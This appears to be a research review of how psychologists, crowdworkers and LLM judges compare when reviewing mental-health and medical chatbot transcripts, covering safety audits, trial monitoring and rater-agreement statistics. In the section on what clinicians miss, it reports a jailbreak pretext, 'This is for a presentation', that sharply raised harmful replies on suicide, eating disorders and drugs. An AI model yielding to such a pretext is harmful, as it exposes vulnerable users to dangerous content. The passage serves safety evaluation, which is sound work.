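The Ash audit is the best evidence here on what psychologists add to software when they read real transcripts. The team looked for at-risk users who got neither crisis resources from the conversational model nor a banner from the safety classifier.

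The LLM judge rated each conversation four times. Two psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had missed, and sorted them into three groups: no risk, a risk where the model had offered crisis resources, and a risk where it had not. A third psychologist settled their disagreements.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
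| Positive judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Share of reviewed conversations with a risk | 16% | 51% |

Over both months, the judge flagged 800 conversations, and the classifier had caught 456 of them. The psychologists read the other 344 and found a risk in 80. In 77 of these, the conversational model had offered crisis resources without prompting from the classifier. It failed to do so in the other three, which were all about self-injury.

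The psychologists read about six conversations for every real case in September and about two in December. The stricter threshold seems worthwhile, since it cut their reading by three-quarters while the number of cases they found fell by less than a quarter.

It is harder to say what the stricter threshold missed. The drop from 45 cases to 35 could be chance, or the December users may have been different. A better comparison would count how many of September's 45 cases had only one or two positive runs, because the December rule would have dropped them. Those may also be the cases where a psychologist is most useful. If a judge flags a conversation on one run and passes it on the next three, the conversation is probably ambiguous, and resolving ambiguity is the main reason to employ a clinician. A strict threshold mostly sends clinicians conversations that the judge flags consistently.

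### How far to trust the failure rate

The audit's reported failure rate is 3 in 800, or 0.38%. The 800 are all the conversations that the judge flagged, and many were not real concerns. The psychologists rejected 264 of the 344 they read, and they did not review the other 456, which the classifier had caught. Among the 80 cases they confirmed, the failure rate was 3.75%. That rate is too high for the product as a whole, because it leaves out the 456 conversations in which the user saw a banner. If all 456 were real concerns, the rate would be 3 in 536, or 0.56%.

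The 536 concerns probably weren't all real. Clinicians found six concerns in the random sample of 600 conversations, which suggests about 200 in the full 20,000. With so few cases, the plausible range is roughly 75 to 430, which is still below 536.

None of these rates covers conversations that both the judge and the classifier missed. Only the random sample can test for those, and it contained no failures, since the model had offered crisis resources in all six cases. By a standard rule of thumb, finding no failures in 600 conversations means the true rate is probably below 3 in 600, or 0.5% of all conversations. Only about 1% of conversations contained a concern, so a failure rate of 0.5% could mean that half of the users at risk got no crisis resources. The sample gives no sign that the rate is that high, but six cases are too few to rule it out.

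The audit also covered only suicide and self-injury. The team says extending the method to delusions, mania, substance use or disordered eating would need new judge instructions and fresh checks by clinicians. The audit would have counted the panic case as a conversation with no risk. It might have counted the lithium message the same way, unless the judge treated the remark about everyone's worry as a sign of risk.

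All the users had agreed to share their data for research, and people who agree may be more trusting or less distressed than those who don't. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash, and it partly funded a fifth. The clinicians who read the random sample didn't know the software's classifications, which removes one source of bias. But the company chose what counted as a failure, and a clumsy reply would have passed its test if it included a hotline number.

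### Clinicians who monitored chatbots in trials

In the Therabot trial, 106 people had access to the chatbot. Staff checked every reply, but only after Therabot had sent it, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. If a reply was inappropriate, they contacted the participant to correct it. Jacobson, the trial's senior researcher, personally monitored every message, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*.

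In the Therabot trial, staff stepped in 28 times to address safety concerns or correct the chatbot's responses. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, according to *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, or about 27,000 in total. Staff therefore intervened about once per thousand messages, or once for every four participants. The corrections probably mattered, because participants might well have followed bad advice. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) says they reported trusting Therabot about as much as they would a mental health professional.

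These counts show how often staff intervened, which may differ from how often they should have. They also don't show that the job needed a clinician, because the trial had no second group of readers for comparison. The published example of an inappropriate reply is medical advice, and a generalist with a clear rule could catch many replies of that kind.

The Sona study gives more detail on what clinicians do after a flag. In its second phase, 650 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety used the chatbot for 30 days. A team of counsellors received an alert if a participant reported thoughts of death or self-harm on a standard depression questionnaire, or if a language model found signs of danger in a finished conversation. The study logged 284 alerts from 172 people. Counsellors usually started trying to contact them within minutes, but reached only 73 (42%). The counsellors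 worked around the clock five days a week, and 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend.

The counsellors completed 71 ASQ interviews. In 30, the person answered no to every question. In another 40, the person reported recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt but no thoughts of suicide at that moment. The remaining interview identified an acute risk. Asking people directly therefore established their current risk, which often can't be judged from what they write. Morrin points out that two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind, and that a patient who seems out of touch with reality may pose no danger to anyone.

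Only 50 of the 284 alerts came from conversations, so the questionnaire alone brought at least 122 of the 172 people to the counsellors' attention. Clinicians later reviewed the available conversations of people who had triggered either kind of alert and found no active suicidal thoughts that the software had missed. This supports the software, as Glasner and colleagues say. It also suggests that many people who report such thoughts on a form don't mention them to a chatbot, in which case no reader of the transcript could find them. The questionnaire item is broad, though, and some of those 122 people were probably in little danger.

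The one acute case also came through the questionnaire. The participant triggered an alert at the start of the study and didn't respond to calls, emails or texts. A month later the participant triggered another alert and again didn't answer calls, but replied to a text and then described current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. The clinician contacted the county crisis service, which arranged for the police to visit. The participant told the police there was no suicidal intent and did not go to hospital.

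Clinicians found less in smaller trials. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an alert. A clinician reviewed every alert and judged that none needed a phone call, but the pilot had excluded people with suicidal thoughts. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, therapists could monitor the student chatbot, and the software raised no alerts. Combining results across trials wouldn't help much. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of this research, found that no study had defined what counts as an adverse event and only two described a formal process for recording them. As a result, one of Therabot's corrections might not have appeared in another trial's results.

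### What clinicians miss

Clinicians tend to read a transcript as one person's story, so they are poor at detecting coordinated misuse. The Ash team sent harmful requests about suicide, eating disorders and drugs to several models, without the safeguards of a finished product, and followed each request with "This is for a presentation." The share of harmful replies rose from 6% to 12% for Ash and from 25% to 76% for Kimi K2, a general-purpose model. A psychologist who read that sentence in one transcript might assume the user was a student preparing a talk, but a trust-and-safety reviewer who had seen it in thirty accounts that week would recognise it as a trick. None of these trials tested clinicians on coordinated misuse, so this is a judgment about how the two jobs differ.

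Clinicians can also recognise a bad reply without knowing what caused it. One cause can be the length of the conversation, because language models often get worse as a conversation grows longer. Microsoft temporarily capped the length of Bing chats in 2023 for this reason. OpenAI later tested its models on suicide and self-harm conversations of up to 40 turns. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies less often as the conversations grew longer, while the October version's rate held steady.

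Suppose the assistant in the panic case had suggested small steps in the first week, but by the sixth its replies no longer reflected them. One psychologist might note that the assistant had departed from the treatment plan, while another might not mark the reply at all. The note would be accurate but wouldn't identify the cause, which could be the length of the conversation, a model update or a fault in how the app stores memories. An engineer could start to narrow down the cause by sending the man's latest message in a new chat, with the plan restated at the top, and checking whether the reply improved.

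## Crowdworkers and trained lay readers compared with experts

Several studies have given the same texts to experts and to people without the relevant qualification. The texts were forum posts, short test conversations and chatbot answers that researchers generated for the purpose, and none were flagged transcripts from a deployed therapy, medical or legal assistant. The results are therefore a better guide to the kinds of mistake lay readers make than to how often they would make them when reviewing real flagged conversations.

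### Suicide risk in forum posts

*Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing, Nair and colleagues, 2018) is an early comparison. Four experts in suicide assessment, including a clinician in emergency psychiatry, read posts by 245 users of SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and rated each user's risk as none, low, moderate or severe. Two of the experts had detailed instructions listing warning signs in the user's thoughts, feelings, practical preparations and circumstances. The other two had only the definitions of the four levels and relied on their training. Crowdworkers got the detailed instructions after passing a test of seven clear cases.

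The experts' agreement averaged a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81. The two experts given detailed instructions reached 0.84 and the two without them reached 0.77, but with so few people, the difference could come from the individuals rather than the instructions. The crowdworkers, who assessed a larger set of 865 users, reached 0.55.

The table compares the crowd's combined label with the experts' combined label for the 245 users that both groups read.

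| Experts' label | Users | Crowd: none | Crowd: low | Crowd: moderate | Crowd: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 29 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Low | 50 | 11 | 13 | 20 | 6 |
| Moderate | 115 | 6 | 11 | 47 | 51 |
| Severe | 44 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 34 |

The crowd's ratings matched the experts' for 123 users, were too high for 84 and too low for 38. The crowd identified 34 of the 44 users whom the experts rated at severe risk, but it put 96 users in that category, a precision of 35%. It did better as a first reader that only has to pass on anyone at moderate or severe risk, identifying 140 of 159 such users (88%). It would not have passed on two users whom the experts considered at severe risk.

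Shing and colleagues think overcaution is the better mistake if someone else will look again. Some of the overcaution probably came from the instructions, which barred every reader from lowering a rating because a later post sounded better. The experts without the detailed list also leaned high, rating 53 users above the label from the experts who had it and 23 below. The setting may matter too, since everyone in the sample had posted in a suicide forum. In an earlier study of tweets, which Shing and colleagues cite, two novices made the opposite mistake and saw no distress where an expert saw a little. Crowdworkers might do the same with ordinary chatbot conversations, nearly all of which are harmless.

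*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) repeated parts of this comparison without crowdworkers, using 516 posts from the same forum and a four-level rubric that Kim, a psychiatrist, wrote and applied. Two other psychiatrists then applied the rubric to 20 of the posts with no practice round. The three psychiatrists' ratings of each post were never more than one level apart, though 20 posts is a small sample and all three work in the same hospital department. Like the 2018 crowdworkers, OpenAI's moderation software put too many posts in the most severe category.

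Partial training in the field may not be enough to reach that level of agreement. Three final-year psychology students labelled suicide risk in counselling texts for *PsyGUARD* (2024). They had written guidelines, examples and experts to answer their questions, and their kappa was between 0.51 and 0.57. That is close to the 2018 crowd's figure, but the studies used different categories and statistics.

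### Judging the reply

Lay readers tend to be too lenient when they judge a supportive reply rather than the person asking for help. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowdworkers and LLMs rate 200 conversations in which one side described a personal problem and a human offered support. The 21 rating questions included how far the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions. The three experts were communication scholars who co-authored the study, so it tests knowledge of supportive conversation more than clinical judgment.

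The agreement figures here are weighted kappas, which penalise large disagreements on a scale more than small ones. Median agreement was 0.58 between experts and 0.60 between an LLM and the experts' median rating. For crowdworkers, Kumar and colleagues give 0.33 in their results but 0.20 in their discussion. The 21 individual figures they print have a median of 0.33, which matches the results.

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied that everyone wishes things were different. The experts read this as dismissive, while one crowdworker marked it as validation. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way.

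Despite its good median, the LLM was also weak at judging whether the supporter dismissed the speaker's emotions. Its agreement with the experts on this question was only 0.17, hardly better than the crowd's 0.12. The experts' agreement with one another ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. A deployer reviewing therapy transcripts would probably care about this question more than most of the other 20.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that neither training crowdworkers nor averaging their ratings closes the gap with experts. Their evidence about training is thin, because only one of their four sets of conversations had trained crowdworkers, who received up to an hour of instruction and feedback on 100 ratings. On the three questions for that set, the trained workers' agreement with the experts' median was 0.70, 0.51 and 0.37, while the typical agreement between two experts was 0.53, 0.76 and 0.29. The trained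 workers fell well short on the second question and did at least as well as an expert on the other two. Matching a median is a little easier than matching one person, and the other sets used different questions, so these figures can't isolate the effect of training, but they don't suggest that it failed.

For one set of conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated how understood and cared for the reply made them feel. Crowdworkers, however, came closer to those ratings than the experts did on six of nine questions. They may therefore be a reasonable guide to whether a user will like a reply. But the man with panic attacks liked the apology the assistant wrote for him, and a deployer that judged quality this way would reward the assistant for helping him stay at home.

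*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested lay readers on something close to that case. The study measured endorsement, meaning that a reply accepts the user's explanation of events or moral judgment of other people, or intensifies the user's emotion. GPT-5.6 answered 30 Reddit posts in three styles: its default, a friend and a therapist. About three lay readers rated each of the 90 replies, using a simplified version of the experts' rating form. Two raters from a university's professional counselling programme independently rated 60 of the replies, and their ratings served as the reference.

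The lay majority found endorsement in 18 of the 30 instances where both trained raters found it, a sensitivity of 60%. Its specificity was 86%, so the lay readers mostly erred by missing endorsement. They also rated the friend and therapist styles about equally helpful. In a much larger set of replies rated by LLMs, the friend style had contained more endorsement and less encouragement to see things differently.

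With only 30 instances, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters also often disagreed about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40. Endorsement can be right, for example when someone has treated the user badly. The study shows that lay readers often overlook endorsement, but a clinician would still have to decide when it does harm.

The closest comparison between crowdworkers and trust-and-safety staff is an older study, *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). In it, 123 crowdworkers each rated the same 350 short conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The team excluded 19 of the crowdworkers for careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast. A trust-and-safety expert at Google also labelled each conversation, and a panel of five checked the label.

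The majority view among the remaining 104 crowdworkers differed from the expert's on 34% of the conversations. The majority judged 30% of all conversations safe when the expert called them unsafe, and judged 4% unsafe when the expert called them safe. The sample was meant to contain roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations. If the expert's labels split that way, the majority missed about 60% of the unsafe ones.

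Some of that gap probably reflects the in-house experts' knowledge of the rules more than their skill at noticing danger. They write the company's rating guidelines, and the form covered political opinions and product endorsements as well as serious harm. Aroyo and colleagues also object to treating the crowd's answers as mistakes, because people from different backgrounds can reasonably disagree about what is safe. That objection is much weaker for a wrong dose of medicine than for an offensive joke.

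### Errors in medical answers

A fluent medical answer convinces most lay readers whether or not it is right. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), physicians sorted GPT-3's answers to patients' questions into high and low accuracy. Lay participants then rated 95% of the high-accuracy answers as valid, along with 87% of the low-accuracy answers and 81% of answers written by doctors. GPT-3 is now very old, and the low-accuracy group included answers that the physicians merely doubted. The participants were also imagining themselves as patients and had not been told to check anything, so the results reflect first impressions.

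*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) reports a much harder test of careful reading. It used 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Some of the answers contained an error deliberately introduced through a prompt. Twenty first-pass readers judged each answer as a whole and then section by section. GPT-5 also checked the sections as an LLM judge.

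If the readers disagreed with one another or with the judge, the section usually went to adjudicators, who were general practitioners and a separate group of fact-checkers required to look for published evidence. The resulting reference set of errors relied on the practitioners' decisions. An individual first-pass reader found 21% of those errors. When a reader reported an error, the practitioners usually agreed, and precision was 87%.

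The three kinds of first-pass reader did not rank as their qualifications would suggest:

| | AI researchers | Students in medical training | Medical experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of readers | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Had to find a source | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share of errors found | 37% | 22% | 12% |
| Precision | 90% | 89% | 80% |

The comparison does not show that AI researchers know more medicine than doctors. The researchers and students had to find at least one source for each answer, while the medical experts could rely on memory. Each group also read different answers, not assigned at random, so one group's answers may have been harder. With six or eight people in a group, one or two diligent readers could change a group's figure a lot.

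The definition of an error also changed between the two stages. The first-pass instructions did not require readers to check references, but the adjudicators could count a false reference as a minor error. A medical expert who skipped the references and ignored trivial slips might have read sensibly and still scored badly. Counting only major errors would be a fairer test.

The same study reports a sensitivity of 71% for the LLM judge, which is too high because the judge's own flags helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw. Suppose a set of answers contains 100 errors. The judge finds 60 and a group of people finds 20, 10 of which the judge also found. Only the 70 errors found by the judge or the people can reach the adjudicators and be included in the reference. Measured against that reference, the judge's sensitivity is 86% (60 of 70) instead of 60%, and the people's is 29%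 (20 of 70) instead of 20%, so the judge's figure is inflated by more percentage points.

Cecil and Freedman checked for this by running the judge again and scoring the new flags, which had played no part in choosing the sections. The median over nine runs was 67% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The GPT-5 runs may have benefited from repeating the original judge's choices, so the Gemini figure, still nearly three times the first-pass readers' 21%, is probably the better estimate. But the reference itself is uncertain. Two practitioners who adjudicated the same section agreed 81% of the time, but alpha was only 0.05 because they called almost everything an error.

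The most useful comparison may be between the medical experts in the first pass and the practitioners who adjudicated. Both groups had medical qualifications, yet the experts found only 12% of the errors that the practitioners confirmed. The experts had to find errors in long answers that were mostly right. The practitioners saw a short excerpt, knew that someone had already objected to it, and could read the objection. They called 65% of the excerpts wrong before seeing the comments and another 20% afterwards, so some may have deferred to a persuasive comment. Still, it seems much easier to confirm a suspected error than to find one unprompted.

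Errors are harder to find when reviewers read an answer as a whole. Most of the longer answers that first-pass readers had rated fully accurate overall contained at least one section with an error. Specialists' labels can be incomplete for similar reasons. When Cecil and Freedman ran the judge on MedExpert, an existing set of expert-labelled medical answers, practitioners reviewed 65 sections that the judge had flagged but the original experts had passed. They found errors in 51, although some were minor or outside what the original experts had been looking for.

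### Combining several lay labels

The usual way to combine crowdworkers' labels is to take the majority answer of three or five people, which works well if they make unrelated mistakes. Suppose five readers each judge a transcript correctly 70% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
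- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The total is 0.837, so five mediocre readers together are right about 84% of the time.

The same readers could still average 70% but make most of their mistakes on the same transcripts. Of 100 transcripts, say 60 are plain, and each reader gets them right 90% of the time. The other 40 contain a kind but harmful reply, like the one in the panic case, and each reader recognises the harm only 40% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the majority is right on 99% of the plain transcripts and 32% of the harmful ones. That makes about 72 correct out of 100, barely more than the 70 a single reader would average.

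More readers would make this worse. A majority vote of 101 readers would be right on nearly all the plain transcripts and about 2% of the harmful ones, or 61 transcripts in total. The vote would also look very reliable, because a second panel of 101 would give nearly the same answers. The DICES result may be a real example, since a majority of 104 people passed many conversations that the expert called unsafe.

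Combining crowdworkers' labels can also make individual crowdworkers look better than they are. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) compared experts, crowdworkers and ChatGPT on online comments. Majority voting smoothed out individual differences and brought the crowd's label closer to the experts', but the crowdworkers agreed much less with one another. A deployer that tests a panel of five but then uses one reader to save money should expect worse results than the test showed.

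Majority voting counts every reader equally, but the Dawid–Skene model, which Shing and colleagues used to combine their experts' ratings, weights each reader's labels by their estimated reliability. It doesn't need an answer key. It starts with a guess at the true labels, often the majority vote, and estimates how often each reader flags the apparently unsafe transcripts and the apparently safe ones. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

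For each transcript, the model multiplies how common unsafe transcripts are by the probability that each reader would give the label they gave if this one were unsafe. It does the same for safe, then compares the two results. Suppose reader A flags 90% of unsafe transcripts and 10% of safe ones, while readers B and C each flag 60% of unsafe ones and 40% of safe ones. A flags a transcript and the other two pass it. If safe and unsafe transcripts are equally common, the comparison is:

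- unsafe: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072
- safe: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

The probability that the transcript is unsafe is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018), or 80%, even though the majority passed it. If only one transcript in ten were unsafe, the probability given the same three labels would be 31%.

This helps with careless or poorly performing readers, but the basic model also assumes that readers make mistakes independently of one another for any given true label. If four readers out of five miss every harmful but kind reply, the model will tend to treat their shared answer as correct and rate the fifth reader as less accurate, even though the fifth might be the only one with clinical training. To detect this problem, a deployer needs some transcripts that experts have labelled independently, including enough subtle cases. Seven clear test cases like those in the 2018 study would not reveal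 it.

### Where credentials matter

Attention explains part of the gap between crowdworkers and experts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared subject experts, crowdworkers, LLMs and three of the study's own authors, who were not specialists in all the subjects. On texts that the LLMs labelled consistently, the experts agreed with one another 93% of the time, the authors about as often, and crowdworkers much less. On texts that divided the LLMs, agreement fell to 60% among the experts and dropped similarly among the authors. The authors had an unusually strong reason to read carefully, so a paid generalist's agreement rate might be somewhere between theirs and the crowdworkers'. A high agreement rate also doesn't mean that the authors would have noticed a clinical problem.

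Checking a factual claim seems to depend more on time and sources than on a professional licence. In Cecil and Freedman's study, fact-checkers earned about $30 an hour and general practitioners $130. The two groups gave the same verdict 73% of the time, but their agreement was low after correcting for chance. First-pass readers' sensitivity was 20% when measured against one group's decisions and 21% against the other's. A deployer could reasonably have fact-checkers look up drug doses, phone numbers and quoted guidelines, and reserve clinicians for claims where published sources conflict or the answer depends on the patient.

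Lay readers with detailed instructions also seem able to screen for open signs of suicide risk, if someone qualified reviews what they pass on. Grading the risk is harder for them. The 2018 crowd rated 51 of the 115 moderate cases as severe. In a live queue, that mistake could send the police to a person who needed someone to talk to.

The lithium message probably needs less expertise than it first seems. A generalist instructed to look up any medication a user had stopped could find the danger in a few minutes. The panic reply is harder because it contains no false statement to look up. A clinician could write a rule to flag any reply that helps a user avoid something they fear, and some lay readers would apply it well. But Chi and colleagues' lay readers worked from written definitions of endorsement, and their majority judgment still missed 12 of the 30 instances. Practice with feedback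 from a clinician might have helped, though Chi and colleagues didn't test that.

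## Why experts disagree with one another

A clinician's feedback can improve lay readers' judgment only if other clinicians would give the same feedback, and often they wouldn't. In Chi and colleagues' study, the trained raters who judged endorsement reached a kappa of just 0.40, and a panel of psychiatrists agreed even less on broader questions. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated users and test questions. The Ash audit, in which psychologists agreed on 97% of real transcripts, is an exception.

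### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three US-trained psychiatrists rate answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction, and each model answered all 90. The psychiatrists saw one message and answer at a time, without knowing which model wrote the answer. After a 90-minute training session on the rating form, with practice examples, they scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy, the severity of any harm, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the answer explained the limits of an AI system and when to see a professional.

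The intraclass correlations (ICCs), which measure agreement between raters, ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, all usually considered poor. For boundaries, differences between the answers accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

The ICC of 0.2 is partly due to most answers getting good marks. When answers barely differ, small differences between raters make up most of the variation. Kappa similarly falls when nearly every transcript is safe. A typical score was about half a point from the three raters' average, so the low ICC here doesn't usually mean that one psychiatrist found an answer excellent and another found it dangerous.

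Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. Scores lay 0.60 of a point from the panel's average on suicide and 0.57 on self-harm, compared with 0.46 on ADHD, and seven of the ten most disputed answers involved suicide or self-harm. But answers to users with hallucinations divided the panel as much as answers about suicide did. The 0.14-point difference between suicide and ADHD is also small compared with the differences between individual psychiatrists, which reached 1.69 points on boundaries.

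### Three outlooks

Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for about an hour. Psychiatrist A first checked whether an answer could hurt someone, and gave high marks to answers that couldn't, even if they missed a chance to help. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and said a perfectly safe answer could be so cold that the person closes the chat and never tries again. Psychiatrist C stressed how little a chatbot knows about a user's culture, isolation and access to care, and so wanted it to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional.

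The experts disagreed most clearly about boundaries. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Expert A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. A was satisfied if an answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, while C wanted an explicit reminder and was surprised at how few answers had one.

Averaging the scores hides this disagreement. The average of A's 4 and C's 2 is 3, which the form defines as a partial disclaimer on an answer that is still slightly too directive, and neither psychiatrist thought that. A deployer that stored only the average would see a series of mediocre answers and miss the dispute over whether a chatbot must keep telling people what it is.

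Hiring more psychiatrists would make the average steadier without settling the dispute. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Across all eight qualities, the reliability (r) of a single psychiatrist's ratings was 0.269. Averaging the ratings of three psychiatrists raises it to 0.52, and averaging nine would raise it to 0.77, which is conventionally considered excellent. But the average rating would depend on how many psychiatrists of each outlook the deployer happened to hire.

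The study included only three people, so it can't show how common these outlooks are. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so it also can't show whether a view was settled or passing. Parts of the rating form also cast doubt on the explanation. A 2 on boundaries means that the answer has no disclaimer and also oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, so an answer with only the first fault has no obvious place on the scale. C seems to have marked the missing disclaimer and A the absence of overstepping, so asking about each separately might have removed much of the conflict.

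The harm scales are harder to interpret. On the form, 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely and 5 means no foreseeable harm, but Jafari and colleagues discuss high scores as signs of more harm. C gave the highest scores on both scales, averaging more than 4.7. Jafari and colleagues conclude that C saw the answers as unusually dangerous, but by the form's definitions C saw them as almost harmless.

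### Studies with higher agreement

Clinicians working on VERA-MH, Spring Health's suicide-safety test, also disagreed often at first. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) reported that when 15 clinicians rated an early set of simulated conversations, any two of them gave different ratings 57% of the time. The team blamed limited training and unclear answer options. For the later validation, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, it split the five safety dimensions into 30 specific items, trained six clinicians and gave them feedback after every 30 conversations. Pairs of clinicians then differed on 229 of 1,350 comparisons (17%), and alpha was 0.77.

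That is a large improvement, but the team changed the form, the raters, the training and the conversations at once. The six clinicians also worked for the company that designed the test, and according to the validation paper, a shared workplace culture may have raised their agreement.

*SAFE-Teen* used a more varied group of ten clinicians. They reviewed 30 simulated conversations, three clinicians to each, and alpha was 0.55. On 46 of the 658 judgments, the three clinicians gave three different answers.

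In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 151 simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. Pairs of clinicians gave the same answer 98.2% of the time on items about the chatbot's clinical judgment, but only 65.7% of the time on whether the user's suicide risk was absent, low, high or imminent. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, and the higher one may overstate how reliably clinicians agree if nearly all the replies they saw were good. In the main test, chatbots averaged 99.8 out of 100 on clinical judgment.

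Agreement was much lower when clinicians gave a general impression of a short exchange. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked 27 clinicians to rate how concerning a chatbot's behaviour was at one point in a simulated conversation. The 488 ratings had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.31, close to the best result from Jafari and colleagues' panel.

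*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed ratings from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. In these ratings, 186 physicians gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether an answer met a written criterion, usually with two physicians to a case. They disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. The physicians said yes 77% of the time, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would disagree in only 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Chance-corrected agreement is about 1 − 0.225 / 0.354, or 0.36.

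In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians mark short LLM answers to exam-style questions as correct or incorrect, with a reference answer in view. The physicians had no practice round or discussion, but their average pairwise kappa was 0.61.

| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
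|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | Eight qualities of one answer, from 1 to 5 | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 27 clinicians | How concerning one chatbot turn was | ICC 0.31 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians | Whether an answer met a written criterion | Kappa about 0.36 |
| *SAFE-Teen* | 10 clinicians | Whether each safety criterion applied, and how well the chatbot met it | Alpha 0.55 |
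| Philipp and colleagues | 10 physicians | Whether a short answer was correct | Kappa 0.61 |
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | 6 clinicians | Five safety dimensions, through 30 items | Alpha 0.77 |
| Vowels and colleagues | 6 clinicians | Risk exploration and conduct, item by item | 89% raw agreement |

The measures differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

### What explains the differences

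Narrow questions seem to help experts agree. The best evidence comes from Philipp and colleagues, because the same physicians answered two kinds of question about the same material. Their kappa was 0.61 on whether an answer was correct, but their alpha was only 0.21 on whether the question was easy, medium or hard. Difficulty depends on what a doctor already knows, and the physicians had no reference answer for it. Narrow questions aren't enough, though, since the HealthBench physicians also answered yes-or-no questions and their agreement was poor.

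The wording of the criteria explained little of the disagreement among physicians in HealthBench. They disagreed slightly more on criteria that called for an evaluation than on those that called for a factual check, but this difference explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. Which of the 34 criteria a case used explained 4% to 7% of the variation.

A badly designed item can still greatly reduce agreement on a particular form, as the boundaries scale shows. The VERA-MH form has a similar weakness. In 63 of the 229 disagreements, one clinician chose the best rating, "best practice", and the other chose the worst, "high potential for harm". A small difference in judgment can produce this split, because the form gives a whole dimension the worst rating if the chatbot fails a single item. One item is whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about safety or suicidal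 thoughts. If the chatbot asked, "Are you going to be OK tonight?", two clinicians could agree that this was kind but slightly vague, disagree on whether it counted as clear, and give opposite ratings.

Calibration, in which raters practise together and compare their answers, has a mixed record. The two rounds of VERA-MH suggest it helps a lot. After two calibration rounds, clinicians in SAFE-Teen still disagreed about when a criterion applied and how much credit a partly adequate reply deserved. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists agreed poorly despite a calibration session, while Philipp and colleagues' physicians agreed fairly well without one. None of these studies compared trained and untrained clinicians on the same material, so the size of the effect is unknown.

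Among the explanations for disagreement in HealthBench, missing context has the strongest support. A separate group of physicians sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Disagreement was 28.0% where the user had left out information or phrased something ambiguously, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Perhaps doctors can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good answer should say so, but each has to guess when facts about the patient are missing. Psychiatrist B likewise told the interviewers that another rater might imagine a different person receiving the answer.

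A reviewer of flagged transcripts often sees only one of a user's many conversations. A psychiatrist who reads only the lithium message has to guess whether the woman has attempted suicide before, whether her prescriber knows and whether she lives alone. Showing reviewers her earlier conversations might bring their answers closer together without extra training. The gain could be modest, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement among HealthBench cases.

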